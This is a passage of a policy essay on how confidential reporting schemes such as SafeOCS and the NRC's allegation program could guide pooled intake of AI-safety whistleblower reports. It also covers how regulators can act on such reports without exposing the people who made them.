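SafeOCS, a US program for offshore oil and gas, tried to include employees. The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), set it up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), which has no power to fine anyone, runs it. When SafeOCS opened in May 2015, both employees and companies could report near misses. By July 2018 only companies were reporting, according to *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program* (Collia and Pittman, 2018).

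The companies had wanted to supply the data themselves from the start. At public meetings in 2014, they said they preferred not to place the burden on individual employees and suggested that it would be more effective for companies to verify the information and then submit it (Collia and Moreau 2019, *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data*). This arrangement probably makes the data cleaner, but it also means that an event may never reach the pool if management would rather not discuss it.

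SafeOCS reporters have much stronger legal protection than AI reporters do. Under CIPSEA, a federal law on statistical confidentiality, courts and other agencies cannot obtain a SafeOCS report, and the public cannot request one. BTS may use the reports only for statistics, unless the respondent consents to another use. An official who deliberately reveals who made a report commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to SafeOCS.

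Companies must report failures of the equipment that keeps a well under control, but even the regulator, BSEE, sees very little of what they report. When a company files a report, BTS automatically emails BSEE the date, the company's name and ID and a reference number, but not what failed. BSEE uses these details to check that companies are complying.

BTS also collects voluntary company reports of near misses and other events. In a trial with nine companies, it converted their data to common categories and merged reports of the same event, such as those from a well's operator and its drilling contractor. Company representatives helped with the analysis but could see only their own data and the combined results. A review board then checked the draft for anything that might identify a contributor. The company representatives sat on this board during the trial, but the plan was to separate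 the two groups afterwards. By the time BSEE announced a public dashboard, the voluntary data covered more than 11,900 events from 2018 to 2020, and each operator could compare its own record with the combined one, according to BSEE's *new web based dashboard enhances access*.

The annual reports on equipment failures show that a pool can give engineers useful detail without naming the equipment's owners. In 2023, nine of the 22 operators active in the Gulf of Mexico reported 337 failures, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023). The reports show which valves and seals fail most often and why. For example, wear and tear caused 46 percent of the failures in subsea systems between 2017 and 2023, and design problems caused 15 percent.

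BTS also checks the reports against the weekly accounts of rig activity that operators must send the regulator. It used these accounts to calculate failures per day of operation, and found 51 cases from 2019 to 2023 in which an operator had taken a blowout preventer (the stack of valves that seals a well in an emergency) out of service because of a failure and not told SafeOCS. A pool of AI reports would need a similar outside record, such as a count of all the safety tests each developer ran. Without one, nobody could tell from the pool whether a developer that reported nothing had no problems or just hadn't reported them.

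The operators' anonymity is less complete. One chart gives them numbers instead of names and leaves out those with less than 1 percent of the activity. But it also shows each remaining operator's share, from which people in the industry can probably guess some of the names. The report also mentions a 2023 failure that released 48 barrels of fluid into the sea. Operators have to report spills to BSEE separately, so BSEE can probably work out which operator had that failure.

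### Where reports about AI go

In December 2026, the public authorities that receive reports about AI developers include these four.

| Recipient | Who reports | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers, who must, and members of the public, who may | Critical safety incidents |
| California's attorney general | Employees | Catastrophic risks and violations of law |
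| New York's attorney general | Any worker with inside knowledge | Unsafe or illegal conduct in developing AI |
| The European AI Office | People who work for or with a model provider | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act |

Reports by employees need different protection from reports by companies. When a developer reports its own incident, only the developer is at risk, so withholding its name from the public protects it. Withholding that name doesn't stop the developer from identifying an employee who reports the same incident.

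California's SB 53 treats incident reports and employees' reports separately. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them and may also review reports from the public. Employees have legal protection if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and inform the board every quarter.

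Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law. The risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But any employee is protected when reporting a suspected violation, including a large developer's misleading statement about catastrophic risk or failure to follow its own published safety framework. The repeated test in the fictional example probably fits better as a suspected violation, because the company had promised to hold back a model above the threshold.

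Disclosing a reporter's legal category can narrow the group of people who might have made the report. If the attorney general's staff tell a developer that a covered employee has reported a catastrophic risk, they rule out everyone there who isn't covered. The courts have not settled who counts as covered, so the remaining group could be a small safety team or a large part of the staff. Officials can avoid the problem by asking about the risk without saying which part of the law the reporter used.

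The law may also enlarge the set of people who could have made a report. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a developer that has reported an incident has a reason to tell its staff, so that they don't also report it to the attorney general. More people then know about the incident, which better hides anyone who later reports how the company handled it.

Incident reports and covered employees' reports are both exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or a developer's lawyer cannot obtain them through a records request. But the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, they must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list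 doesn't include the anonymity of the person who made the report. Each additional recipient could leak an employee's report, so officials should edit it before forwarding it, even though the law doesn't tell them to.

SB 53 protects employees in what the state publishes. Besides the Office of Emergency Services' summary of incidents, the law requires the attorney general to produce an annual summary of covered employees' reports, starting in January 2027. Both summaries must be anonymized and aggregated, and the attorney general's must not compromise an employee's confidentiality.

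In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, where they can report without giving their names. The invitation covers any conduct in developing AI products that may break state or federal law, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James will also be able to sue companies that break the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. It protects contractors, whom developers often hire to test their models, and covers dangers to the public even when no law is broken.

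The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. Reporters can write in any official EU language and answer the office's questions through the tool without giving their names.

### Anonymous reports in the press

Many insiders have gone to journalists instead. AIWI summarizes 16 anonymous cases about AI safety and leadership from March 2025 to February 2026, most of which became public through the press. It names the company in every case. Seven cases concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. (AIWI's overview page, *Case Studies*, gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI.) The cases are a selection, and some of the sources were government officials, so the counts don't measure how often AI employees report.

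A newspaper can pool reports from many people at one company. In one case, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for sexual images of children. These workers labeled data, a job that many people do, so naming the company probably did little to help xAI identify which of them had spoken.

Another case is closer to the fictional example. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing, one of whom had tested the model o3, told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for tests from months to days. METR corroborated this, according to AIWI. Far fewer people know how a company schedules its safety tests than label its data, so these sources took a greater risk. A pooled finding that "a developer" had cut its testing time would have done little to reduce that risk, because OpenAI would have known whether it had cut its own. Pooling might have helped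 if several developers had cut theirs.

### Evaluators inside more than one developer

METR may become a shared intake for reports from several employers, though it wasn't designed as one. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with four evaluators, including METR. The evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

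An employee who is worried about a test could mention it to an outside evaluator such as METR during their regular work together. That conversation would be routine, unlike a visit to a whistleblowing website. The evaluator also understands the subject and may already have access to the logs. If staff at two developers mention similar problems, the same organization hears about both.

Reporting to outside evaluators has little legal protection. They are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not protect evaluators themselves from retaliation. Evaluators also need the developer's permission for access. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI may make others hesitate to talk to evaluators. He says he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR. Calendars and message logs would show who spoke with an evaluator shortly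 before it began asking questions.

METR's position would not hide much from the public either. If it wrote that "one of the developers we work in" had repeated a test until the model passed, readers who knew of only two such developers would have a 50% chance of guessing which one it was. An evaluator that wants to hear employees' concerns should agree with each developer beforehand, in writing, that it may keep its sources secret and that staff may speak to it freely.

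### Totals from very few companies

California's first annual summaries will cover an industry with very few companies. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it classes them as large if their annual revenue is over $500 million. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large.

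That count was probably too low even then, because companies often don't disclose how much computation they use. Anthropic had published a framework for complying with the law the month before, so it evidently expected to be covered. If Google and Meta have also crossed the threshold, there are five frontier developers in December 2026, though nobody can confirm this from public information alone.

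When only two developers report, each can work out the other's count from the total. If the state publishes a total of five incidents, a developer that reported three knows that the other reported two. For this reason, US statistical agencies routinely require at least three contributors to any published figure, according to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a review from about 2004 by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. If only one developer counts as large, any statement about "large developers" is about that company.

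Five developers would satisfy the rule of three, but one of them may account for most of the total. If they report 12, 5, 1, 1 and 0 incidents, the total is 19. The developer that reported 5 can subtract its own figure and conclude that the largest contributor reported at most 14, which is close to the true 12. To prevent this, the Department of Agriculture's research service withholds a figure if one contributor accounts for 60 percent or more of it, and here the largest accounts for 63 percent. Other agencies withhold a figure if all the contributors except the two largest add up to less than a certain percentage of the largest. Here they add up to 2, or 17 percent of 12, so a limit of 20 percent would also keep the total secret.

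Withholding one number is often not enough to hide it. If a summary gives a total of nine incidents in three categories, and counts of five and three for two of them, anybody can work out that the third count is one. Agencies therefore withhold a second number to protect the first, and compare their tables with what others have published. California and New York would have to do this together if both published totals about the same companies.

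These rules were designed to keep companies' figures secret, but a total that satisfies them can still expose an employee. California's summary covers all incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, including any that members of the public reported. Suppose a developer reported two incidents and learns from the press that the only other developer to have any incidents reported one. If the state's total is four, somebody else reported the fourth. If the first developer had kept an incident to itself, it would have good reason to suspect its own staff. Publishing a range, such as "fewer than ten", would prevent this deduction.

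The summary of employees' reports is riskier, because there may be very few reports in a year. Even a count by subject could reveal too much. If it shows one report about misleading statements on safety tests, a developer that made such a statement that year will assume the report is about that statement. Combining several years or using very broad subjects would help, but the legislature would learn almost nothing from a summary that gives only a range, such as "one to ten reports about safety".

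Uneven suspicion effectively shrinks the pool for outsiders too. AIWI's 16 press cases cover four companies, but 13 concern OpenAI or xAI. If an outsider used these shares to guess which company an unnamed report was about, the pool's effective size would be about 3.2 companies, and always guessing OpenAI would be right 44 percent of the time.

The pool could also shrink. California may allow developers to comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of SB 53's reporting requirement, and the federal rule need not require them to send anything to California. If two of five developers took this option, the state's total would cover only three.

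When one company dominates a figure, some statistical agencies ask it for permission to publish. This is sensible for incidents that a developer reported itself, but it would be a serious mistake for an employee's report, because the developer would learn from the request that somebody had reported it.

### What the public doesn't learn

If the developer's name is left out, the public doesn't learn which model was involved. A hospital that uses one of five models can't tell whether its own is the one that passed after repeated tests, so it has to distrust all five or none. Similarly, readers of the SafeOCS data can't find out which two operators reported very different numbers of failures despite having about the same amount of activity. BTS suggests that equipment, maintenance or underreporting could explain the difference.

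Naming a company also creates pressure to act. After an anonymous Meta employee revealed a policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, Meta revised the policy, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. AIWI lists these events as consequences of the disclosure, though it can't show what would have happened without the disclosure. If a pooled report had said only that "one developer" had such a policy, nobody would have known to ask Meta.

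The blog Bud's Offshore Energy, in *incident data*, makes a similar complaint about another offshore scheme, which is run by the industry's own safety organization. The blog argues that the scheme puts confidentiality ahead of accountability and sharing information. It proposes that an independent body audit what companies submit, and that reports name the companies responsible for the more serious incidents.

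A finding that doesn't name the developer also unfairly casts suspicion on developers that did nothing wrong, and they can respond by denying it publicly. If four of five developers publish their full test logs to clear themselves, everyone will know the finding is about the fifth. The intake body can't prevent this, and perhaps shouldn't want to, because published logs are good for safety. But it can't promise a reporter that the company's name will stay secret.

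Pooling loses the least useful information when a finding is about a practice, and the most when it is about a product. "Developers sometimes repeat a dangerous-capability test and publish only the passing result" is useful to anyone who writes rules for testing, whichever company it came from. "A model now in public use can help build a weapon" is not much use without the model's name, which somebody with power over the release has to know at once.

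### Designs for a shared AI intake

The least controversial design would be a SafeOCS for AI near misses. Developers would report their own failures to a statistical agency or a nonprofit like MITRE, which would combine the reports and publish what went wrong without names. That organization would need common terms to combine reports from different developers. In January 2026 SafeOCS published a study of subsurface safety valves, which control the flow from a well in an emergency. The study grouped the valves by design features so that engineers could compare valves from different manufacturers, according to SafeOCS's *Latest Updates*. An AI reporting system could likewise describe a test by what it measures and which settings the developer changed, instead of by its internal name.

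The objection is that developers would control what went into the pool. A company that repeated a test until its model passed is unlikely to report this as a near miss. If the law also barred regulators from using the reports, as it does for SafeOCS, the pool could not help stop a dangerous release.

Employees would therefore need their own way to submit reports. Under CIPSEA, only the respondent can consent to another use of the information. If a similar rule treated the employee as the respondent, an intake body could keep the report out of court and away from other agencies by default, and pass it to a regulator only when the employee agreed. The employee would need a way to agree quickly if a model was about to be released. A developer would probably object that its secrets were leaving the company without its consent, but SB 53 already allows employees to take such safety concerns to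 the attorney general.

If one body collected every developer's reports, a single dishonest employee there or a single successful hack could expose reporters at five companies. The body would also be an obvious target for anyone who wanted the developers' secrets. Several separate bodies would limit the damage from a breach, but each would see fewer reports and might miss that two developers had the same problem. Storing employees' names separately from their reports, or deleting the names as NASA does, would make a breach less harmful. It would do little to stop a developer that obtained the unedited reports from looking for those by its own employees and identifying the writers from the content.

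Choosing who runs the body is also difficult, since many qualified experts will have worked for one of the developers. SafeOCS has its outside experts sign non-disclosure agreements backed by criminal penalties. An AI intake could do the same, and could also bar experts from reading reports about a former employer for at least a few years. With only five developers to recruit from, this might leave very few people to read some of the reports.

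## Acting on a report without exposing its author

A pooled intake can leave a developer's name out of everything it publishes, but nobody can stop a dangerous release without questioning that developer, and the questions can reveal much of what was edited out of the report. Suppose a regulator receives the version of the fictional report that 40 people could have written, and asks the developer for the logs of the test whose first result was above the threshold. The developer never sees the report, but it learns from the request which test somebody complained about and that the first result matters. Management will remember the meeting, and the six people who attended will be the first suspects among the 40.

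When a worker raises a safety concern with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors and other uses of radioactive material, the agency may write to the company and ask it to look into the matter. According to the NRC's 2016 staff manual, a company representative will occasionally guess from the letter who raised the concern and ask whether the company may contact that person. Staff should reply that the NRC neither confirms nor denies that anyone came forward, and that the company can talk to whomever it needs to. This reply avoids confirming the guess but does not dispel it.

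Investigators can make it harder to guess who wrote a report by giving each recipient a different version of it, asking for more records than it concerns, or raising the matter during an inspection that would have taken place anyway.

### A separate version for each recipient

Investigators need the most detail. In the fictional example, they should know the name of the test, the scores, the changed settings, the instruction to keep going and who was at the meeting, or they may not recognize the evidence. They rarely need the reporter's name, because the intake body can relay questions and answers. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* describes a similar separation at the NRC, where the staff who handle allegations know the source but the inspectors don't. The official rules, in the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), are looser because they let managers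 give the name to staff assigned to the case if they need it. Other inspectors learn about the concern without the name.

To answer a request for records, the developer needs to know only which records to send, for what period, by when and under what legal power. If the regulator wants the developer to investigate the concern, it has to tell the developer more. When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) write to a company asking it to investigate, they normally summarize the concern and don't forward what the person wrote. If they can't include enough detail without exposing the person, the NRC tells them to inspect the matter themselves or to add their own inspections to the company's investigation.

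The public can wait for an aggregate, such as a pooled finding about several developers. But the developer named in the report will read that too, so it should reveal nothing about the report that the developer couldn't already learn from the investigation. Suppose the regulator asked only for test logs, but its annual summary then mentions "a complaint about pressure to repeat a test". The developer would learn that the reporter knew about the instruction to repeat the test, which points to the six people who knew about it.

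Details can also leak from one version to another in conversation and paperwork. An investigator who has read the full report might ask in the first interview who gave the instruction. The NRC forbids inspectors to take along documents that could reveal the person's identity, and it tells staff to be careful when using old letters as templates, because identifying details can carry over. If a company asks for more detail than staff can safely give, staff reply that they have reviewed the file and can provide nothing further. Before releasing records to the public, staff normally remove "fingerprinting" information, the NRC's term for details that could identify the person alone or in combination.

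Keeping the versions apart becomes harder once a case reaches a hearing. The NRC warns people that it may have to disclose their identity to support an enforcement hearing, obey a court order or investigate deliberate wrongdoing. Investigators should therefore try to prove each point from other evidence, such as the logs. Proving that the instruction was given probably requires a witness, but if investigators interview all six attendees separately, any of them could have confirmed it.

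If a company punishes someone it suspects of making a report, that person may also have to give up confidentiality to get help. The NRC (2023) normally doesn't investigate a retaliation claim if the person wants their name kept confidential, because the NRC can't ask a company how it treated someone without naming them.

### Asking for more than the report concerns

A regulator can hide which test it is interested in by asking for all of them. Suppose the developer ran eight dangerous-capability tests between March and May, and a different group of 40 people could see the results of each. A request for one test leaves 40 possible reporters, or six if management is sure that the complaint came from the meeting. A request for all eight leaves 320 and, if each test is equally likely to have prompted the request, each person has about a 0.3 percent chance of being the reporter.

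Management knows which test it repeated. If it is 80 percent sure that this test prompted the request, each of the 40 people has a 2 percent probability of being the author, hardly less than the 2.5 percent it would be if the regulator had asked for that test alone. Asking for all the tests therefore hides the subject of the report mainly from outsiders and from employees who only process the request.

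A wide request can also give the regulator an independent reason to ask a narrow question. The regulator could start by requesting a list of every run in the period, with its test, date, settings and result. The list would show five runs of one test with changing settings. Anyone who read it would ask why, so the follow-up question would no longer suggest that the regulator had inside information. A list also takes much less work to produce and read than the full logs of eight tests.

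This fails if the developer leaves some runs off the list. The investigators would know from the report that runs were missing, but they couldn't say so without revealing that somebody had told them. They would first have to find traces of those runs elsewhere, for instance in records of computer use.

The regulator can also put the same question to every developer:

> For each dangerous-capability test in the past year, did you change the settings after seeing a result and run the test again? If so, please list all runs and give your reasons.

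As with a pooled finding, this protects the reporter best if several developers have done the same thing. Even a developer that believes it is the only one to have done it can't be sure its own staff prompted the question, since the regulator might have read that test results depend heavily on settings. The answers would also show how common the practice is. But the question has to be worded generally, because one about managers telling staff to continue until a model passes would point to the six even if all five developers received it.

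### Inspections that would have happened anyway

If a labour inspector arrives a week after an argument about safety, the employer will probably suspect a complaint. Article 15(c) of the ILO's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce*, a treaty of the UN's labour agency, therefore requires inspectors to treat the source of a complaint as "absolutely confidential" and to give "no intimation to the employer or his representative" that a complaint led to the visit. National laws may make exceptions.

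The second duty is more useful here because an inspector who admits that there was a complaint gives the employer a reason to look for the person who made it, even without naming anyone. But the rule covers only what inspectors disclose. An employer may still infer a complaint from the visit itself if inspectors rarely come without one. The convention's next article requires them to inspect workplaces as often and as thoroughly as necessary to enforce the law.

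The NRC gives its inspectors more practical instructions. These come from NRC's *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002):

- Don't tell the company that an allegation prompted the inspection unless the board that reviews allegations has instructed you to. If the company asks, say that you can't discuss it.
- Inspect the general area and not just the problem. Start near the problem "but not too closely", since an unusual focus may make the company suspect an allegation.
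- Interview as many people connected with the area as possible, one at a time if you can. Include the person who raised the concern only if a routine inspection would include them.
- If you need to meet that person separately, do it away from the site and don't arrive in an official car.
- Leave the allegation out of the inspection report.

The NRC's 2024 directive keeps the main rule that inspection documents address the problem without mentioning that it came from an allegation. A senior official has to approve telling the company about the allegation.

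Refusing to discuss the reason for an inspection protects people who report hazards only if inspectors refuse every time. If inspectors confirmed that routine visits were routine, a refusal would imply that someone had made a report.

The frequency of ordinary inquiries matters even more. Suppose the developer's management thinks there is a 10 percent chance that somebody has reported the repeated test this quarter. The regulator always asks for the quarter's test records when it has a report, and sometimes when it has none. The table shows what management can infer from a request, assuming that any report would be about the repeated test.

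| How often the regulator asks without a report | Chance that somebody reported | Each of the 6, if only they are suspects | Each of the 40, evenly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 17% | 2.5% |
| In one quarter out of four, at random | 31% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Every quarter | 10% | 1.7% | 0.25% |

If the regulator asks every quarter, management learns nothing from the request, and its estimate of the chance that someone reported stays at 10 percent. Asking at random in 25 percent of the quarters without a report achieves about 75 percent of that reduction in suspicion for much less work. Either way, the requests have to look the same whether or not there is a report. The regulator loses most of the benefit if it normally skims the records but spends two weeks on one test after a report.

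Routine inquiries are also the only method here that does much to protect a reporter when just six people could have written the report, because they can leave the employer unsure whether anyone made one.

It is hard to tell how well these rules work. Under the 2016 manual, the NRC assesses its allegation program every two years, including how well it protects identities. Reviewers can find a letter that revealed who made a report, but they probably can't detect when a company guessed correctly and kept quiet. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* lists retaliation as the largest single category of concern in 2024, although wrongdoing was larger when the agency combined its subcategories. Nuclear workers evidently still believe that companies punish them for speaking up. But the figure can't show whether inspections exposed anyone, because the NRC encourages workers to go to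 their employer first, and many may have done so openly.

### What wider inquiries cost

The NRC can hide an allegation in a routine inspection because it does so many of them. Its basic program takes thousands of inspection hours for each of 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. No regulator would pay for that many inspections just to protect people who report problems, so the protection is a by-product of inspections done for another purpose.

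Wider inquiries also burden companies that did nothing wrong. The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and substantiated 18 percent of the reactor allegations it closed. If reports about AI developers were substantiated at the same rate, and a regulator asked all five developers about each one, it would send about 28 requests for every report it confirmed. Some of the people answering them would be staff who test models for dangerous capabilities. It seems reasonable to ask every developer for a short list of runs, but the regulator should probably wait to request full logs and interviews until the list gives a reason for them.

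Even the NRC saves effort by asking companies to examine concerns themselves where possible, partly because they have ready access to their own staff, equipment and documents. In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to the companies. It wanted "as few" as possible, though it accepted that the NRC would need more staff and money. The current directive has exceptions that fit the fictional report well. The NRC generally doesn't refer a concern to the company when the necessary detail would expose the person who raised it, or when the concern is about senior managers or others who would normally receive the request.

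These methods are also slow. The NRC usually gives a company 30 days to answer and aims to resolve allegations within 180 days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A form for reviewing how offices handled allegations lists a site visit, a phone call and the next inspection as ways to follow up, but the next inspection may be months away.

When a danger is urgent, the NRC normally contacts the company at once, even if this could expose the person who made the report, and tries to let that person know. An AI regulator that learned of a release planned for next week would likewise have to ask specifically about the test that matters. It should tell the person who made the report before asking.

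### Which AI authorities could do this now

California's attorney general can look into a suspected violation of SB 53, and the repeated test probably counts as one. But the Institute for Law & AI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior. It also says both need access to more specialized expertise, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

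SB 53 relies on disclosure and doesn't set up regular inspections. The closest equivalent is the risk summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, usually every quarter. The office could respond to each summary with the same questions, including one about repeated tests. This would need few staff, but it might depend on developers' willingness to answer. The summaries also cover only risks from a company's internal use of its models.

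The European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is better placed to make a broad request. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. The Commission must state the purpose of any request, so it would need to word that purpose broadly enough not to reveal the complaint.

The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic may be the closest equivalent to the NRC's inspectors. They have no legal power to demand anything, but a developer could agree that they will review every dangerous-capability test. They would then ask for the logs of the repeated test whether or not anyone had complained, and a report would only affect which logs they read first.
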